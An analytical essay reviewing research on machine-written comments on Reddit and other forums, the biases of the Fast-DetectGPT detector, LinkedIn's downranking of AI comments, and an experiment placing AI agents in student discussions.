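*Machines in the Crowd?* searched for machine-written text in 51 popular subreddits from 2022 to 2024. It used Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a small language model to calculate how probable a text is compared with slightly altered versions of it. Machine-written text tends to be unusually probable. To avoid false alarms, the study included only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million comments, about 24 percent of the total. It flagged those with an estimated probability of at least 0.99 of being machine-written.

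Machine text was rare overall but made up as much as 9 percent of comments in some communities in some months. The table gives the highest monthly share of machine-written comments in each of the five types of community.

| Type of community | Subreddit | Month | Machine-written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers | February 2023 | 8.5% |
| Social support and advice | r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 | 7.7% |
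| Information seeking | r/askscience | July 2023 | 6.3% |
| Chit-chat | r/funny | May 2023 | 3.1% |
| Discussion | r/politics | September 2023 | 1.3% |

The figure for r/teenagers should be treated with caution because the detector also flagged comments there before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those comments were repetitive and often had no punctuation. The study attributes them to older text generators, but people who paste the same phrase repeatedly could also trigger the detector, since repetition is easy to predict.

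The study then used classifiers to look for social signals in the comments. Machine-written comments scored higher on status-giving (admiration or appreciation) in all five types of community. They scored higher on warmth and emotional support in three types, but lower in discussion communities. They also scored lower on conflict in discussion and identity communities.

The scoring method makes these differences hard to interpret. A comment scores zero if its signal is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the score depends only on the comment's length, falling from nearly 2 for very short comments to nearly 0 for very long ones. The study leaves out the zeros when it compares the two groups, so the differences may reflect length rather than warmth or conflict. The share of comments that passed each threshold would be easier to interpret. Still, the studies of chat models and Moltbook would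 lead one to expect appreciative comments with little conflict.

Engagement, measured as upvotes minus downvotes, was mostly similar for the two groups. Of the study's 102 comparisons, each within one subreddit and month, 26 showed a consistent difference. Machine text scored higher in 25 of those, including ten in a subreddit for relationship advice and seven in r/teenagers. Some of the r/teenagers cases date from before ChatGPT. The comparisons also do not account for a comment's topic or its author's popularity.

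### What the detector misses

Fast-DetectGPT works best on predictable prose, the kind an assistant usually writes. A model that imitates a forum's slang, typos and insults produces less predictable text, which is more likely to pass as human. The detected comments are therefore a biased sample of what models post.

The bias can be large. Suppose half of all machine-written comments sound like an assistant and the detector catches 60 percent of them, but only 5 percent of the others. The share of detected comments that sound like an assistant is then

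(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.92

A researcher using the detector would conclude that almost all machine text on the forum is polite, when only half of it is. The detector would also miss more than two-thirds of the machine-written comments. *Machines in the Crowd?* acknowledges that its estimate is conservative, and lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled it. Lowering the threshold does not remove the bias, however, because a hostile comment in convincing slang may still score too low to be detected.

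Two other features of the method bias the results in the same direction. Formal human writing is more likely to be mistaken for machine writing, which adds polite human comments to the machine sample. The minimum length excludes one-line insults and jokes, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Looking for groups of related posts can help when single messages are hard to classify. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tested detectors on GPT-written messages mixed into real posts, then combined the best detector's results across users, topics and periods. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

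Combining results across many messages reduces the effect of random errors. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human messages, it will flag about 50 in every thousand, usually between 36 and 64, so a rise to 80 would stand out. But a campaign whose messages do not resemble the GPT examples could still go undetected. The study covers the amount and coordination of machine text, so it does not show whether the campaigns made political discussion angrier.

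### LinkedIn's response

In November 2026, LinkedIn began showing AI-generated comments to fewer people. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* that new classifiers mark suspected AI comments as less valuable, which moves them down in the default ranking. LinkedIn also began notifying authors only about comments it considers high-quality. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that views of "slop comments" fell by more than 20 percent in testing.

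That figure presumably covers only comments that LinkedIn identifies as slop. If its classifiers mainly detect an assistant's style, the ranking will reduce bland comments more than provocative ones. It would also give people who automate comments a reason to make them sound less like an assistant, though not necessarily more hostile.

### A blander forum or a more hostile one

The field evidence gives more support to the fear that forums will become blander. Moltbook's comments are milder and more alike than Reddit's, and the machine text found on Reddit seems appreciative and avoids conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that showing their agents real comments did little to change their tone. Agents without personas scored 0.012 higher on toxicity after reading 25 human comments than after reading none, while the gap between them and people averaged 0.080.

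However, bland comments can lower a forum's average toxicity only slightly while most members are human. With the scores from that study, a forum where persona-prompted agents wrote 9 percent of the comments would average

0.91 × 0.108 + 0.09 × 0.035 ≈ 0.101

compared with 0.108 without them, a fall of about 6 percent. If the same 9 percent came from hostile agents that scored 0.5, the average would rise to 0.143, or about a third higher. A few hostile operators could therefore outweigh a larger number of polite ones. The Reddit study found no sign of this, but its detector would be likely to miss it.

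### Changes in people's own comments

Generated comments may matter more if they change what people write. Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether they do with 221 students in nine online discussions over four days. Some discussions had only human members, while others included agents with or without a persona. The topic was harmless, and many students wrote about football or Thanksgiving meals with friends.

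| | People only | With agents, no persona | With agents, persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose comments got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Words per student comment | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Similarity in meaning between student comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The students' comments became more varied when agents took part, even though agents tend to repeat each other in simulations. One likely reason is that the agents asked questions, and students who answer different questions write about different things. Among comments by agents without personas, 68 percent contained questions. The agents did not make students write longer comments or return noticeably more often.

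The evidence for greater variety is weak because there were only nine discussions, and students in the same discussion influence each other. If each condition had three discussions, a two-sided permutation test comparing the human-only discussions with those that had one type of agent could not give a p-value below 0.10, even if all three human-only discussions scored higher than all three with the agent. Pooling the two types of agent would allow a stronger test.

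The experiment also doesn't show whether people become more polite or angrier around machine-written comments, since a friendly discussion of holidays gives them little to argue about. A better test would add both agreeable and hostile agents to a long-running political forum and score only the human members' comments before and after. On ordinary platforms, if members start to write like assistants, a detector may misclassify their comments as machine-written and hide the change that researchers are looking for.
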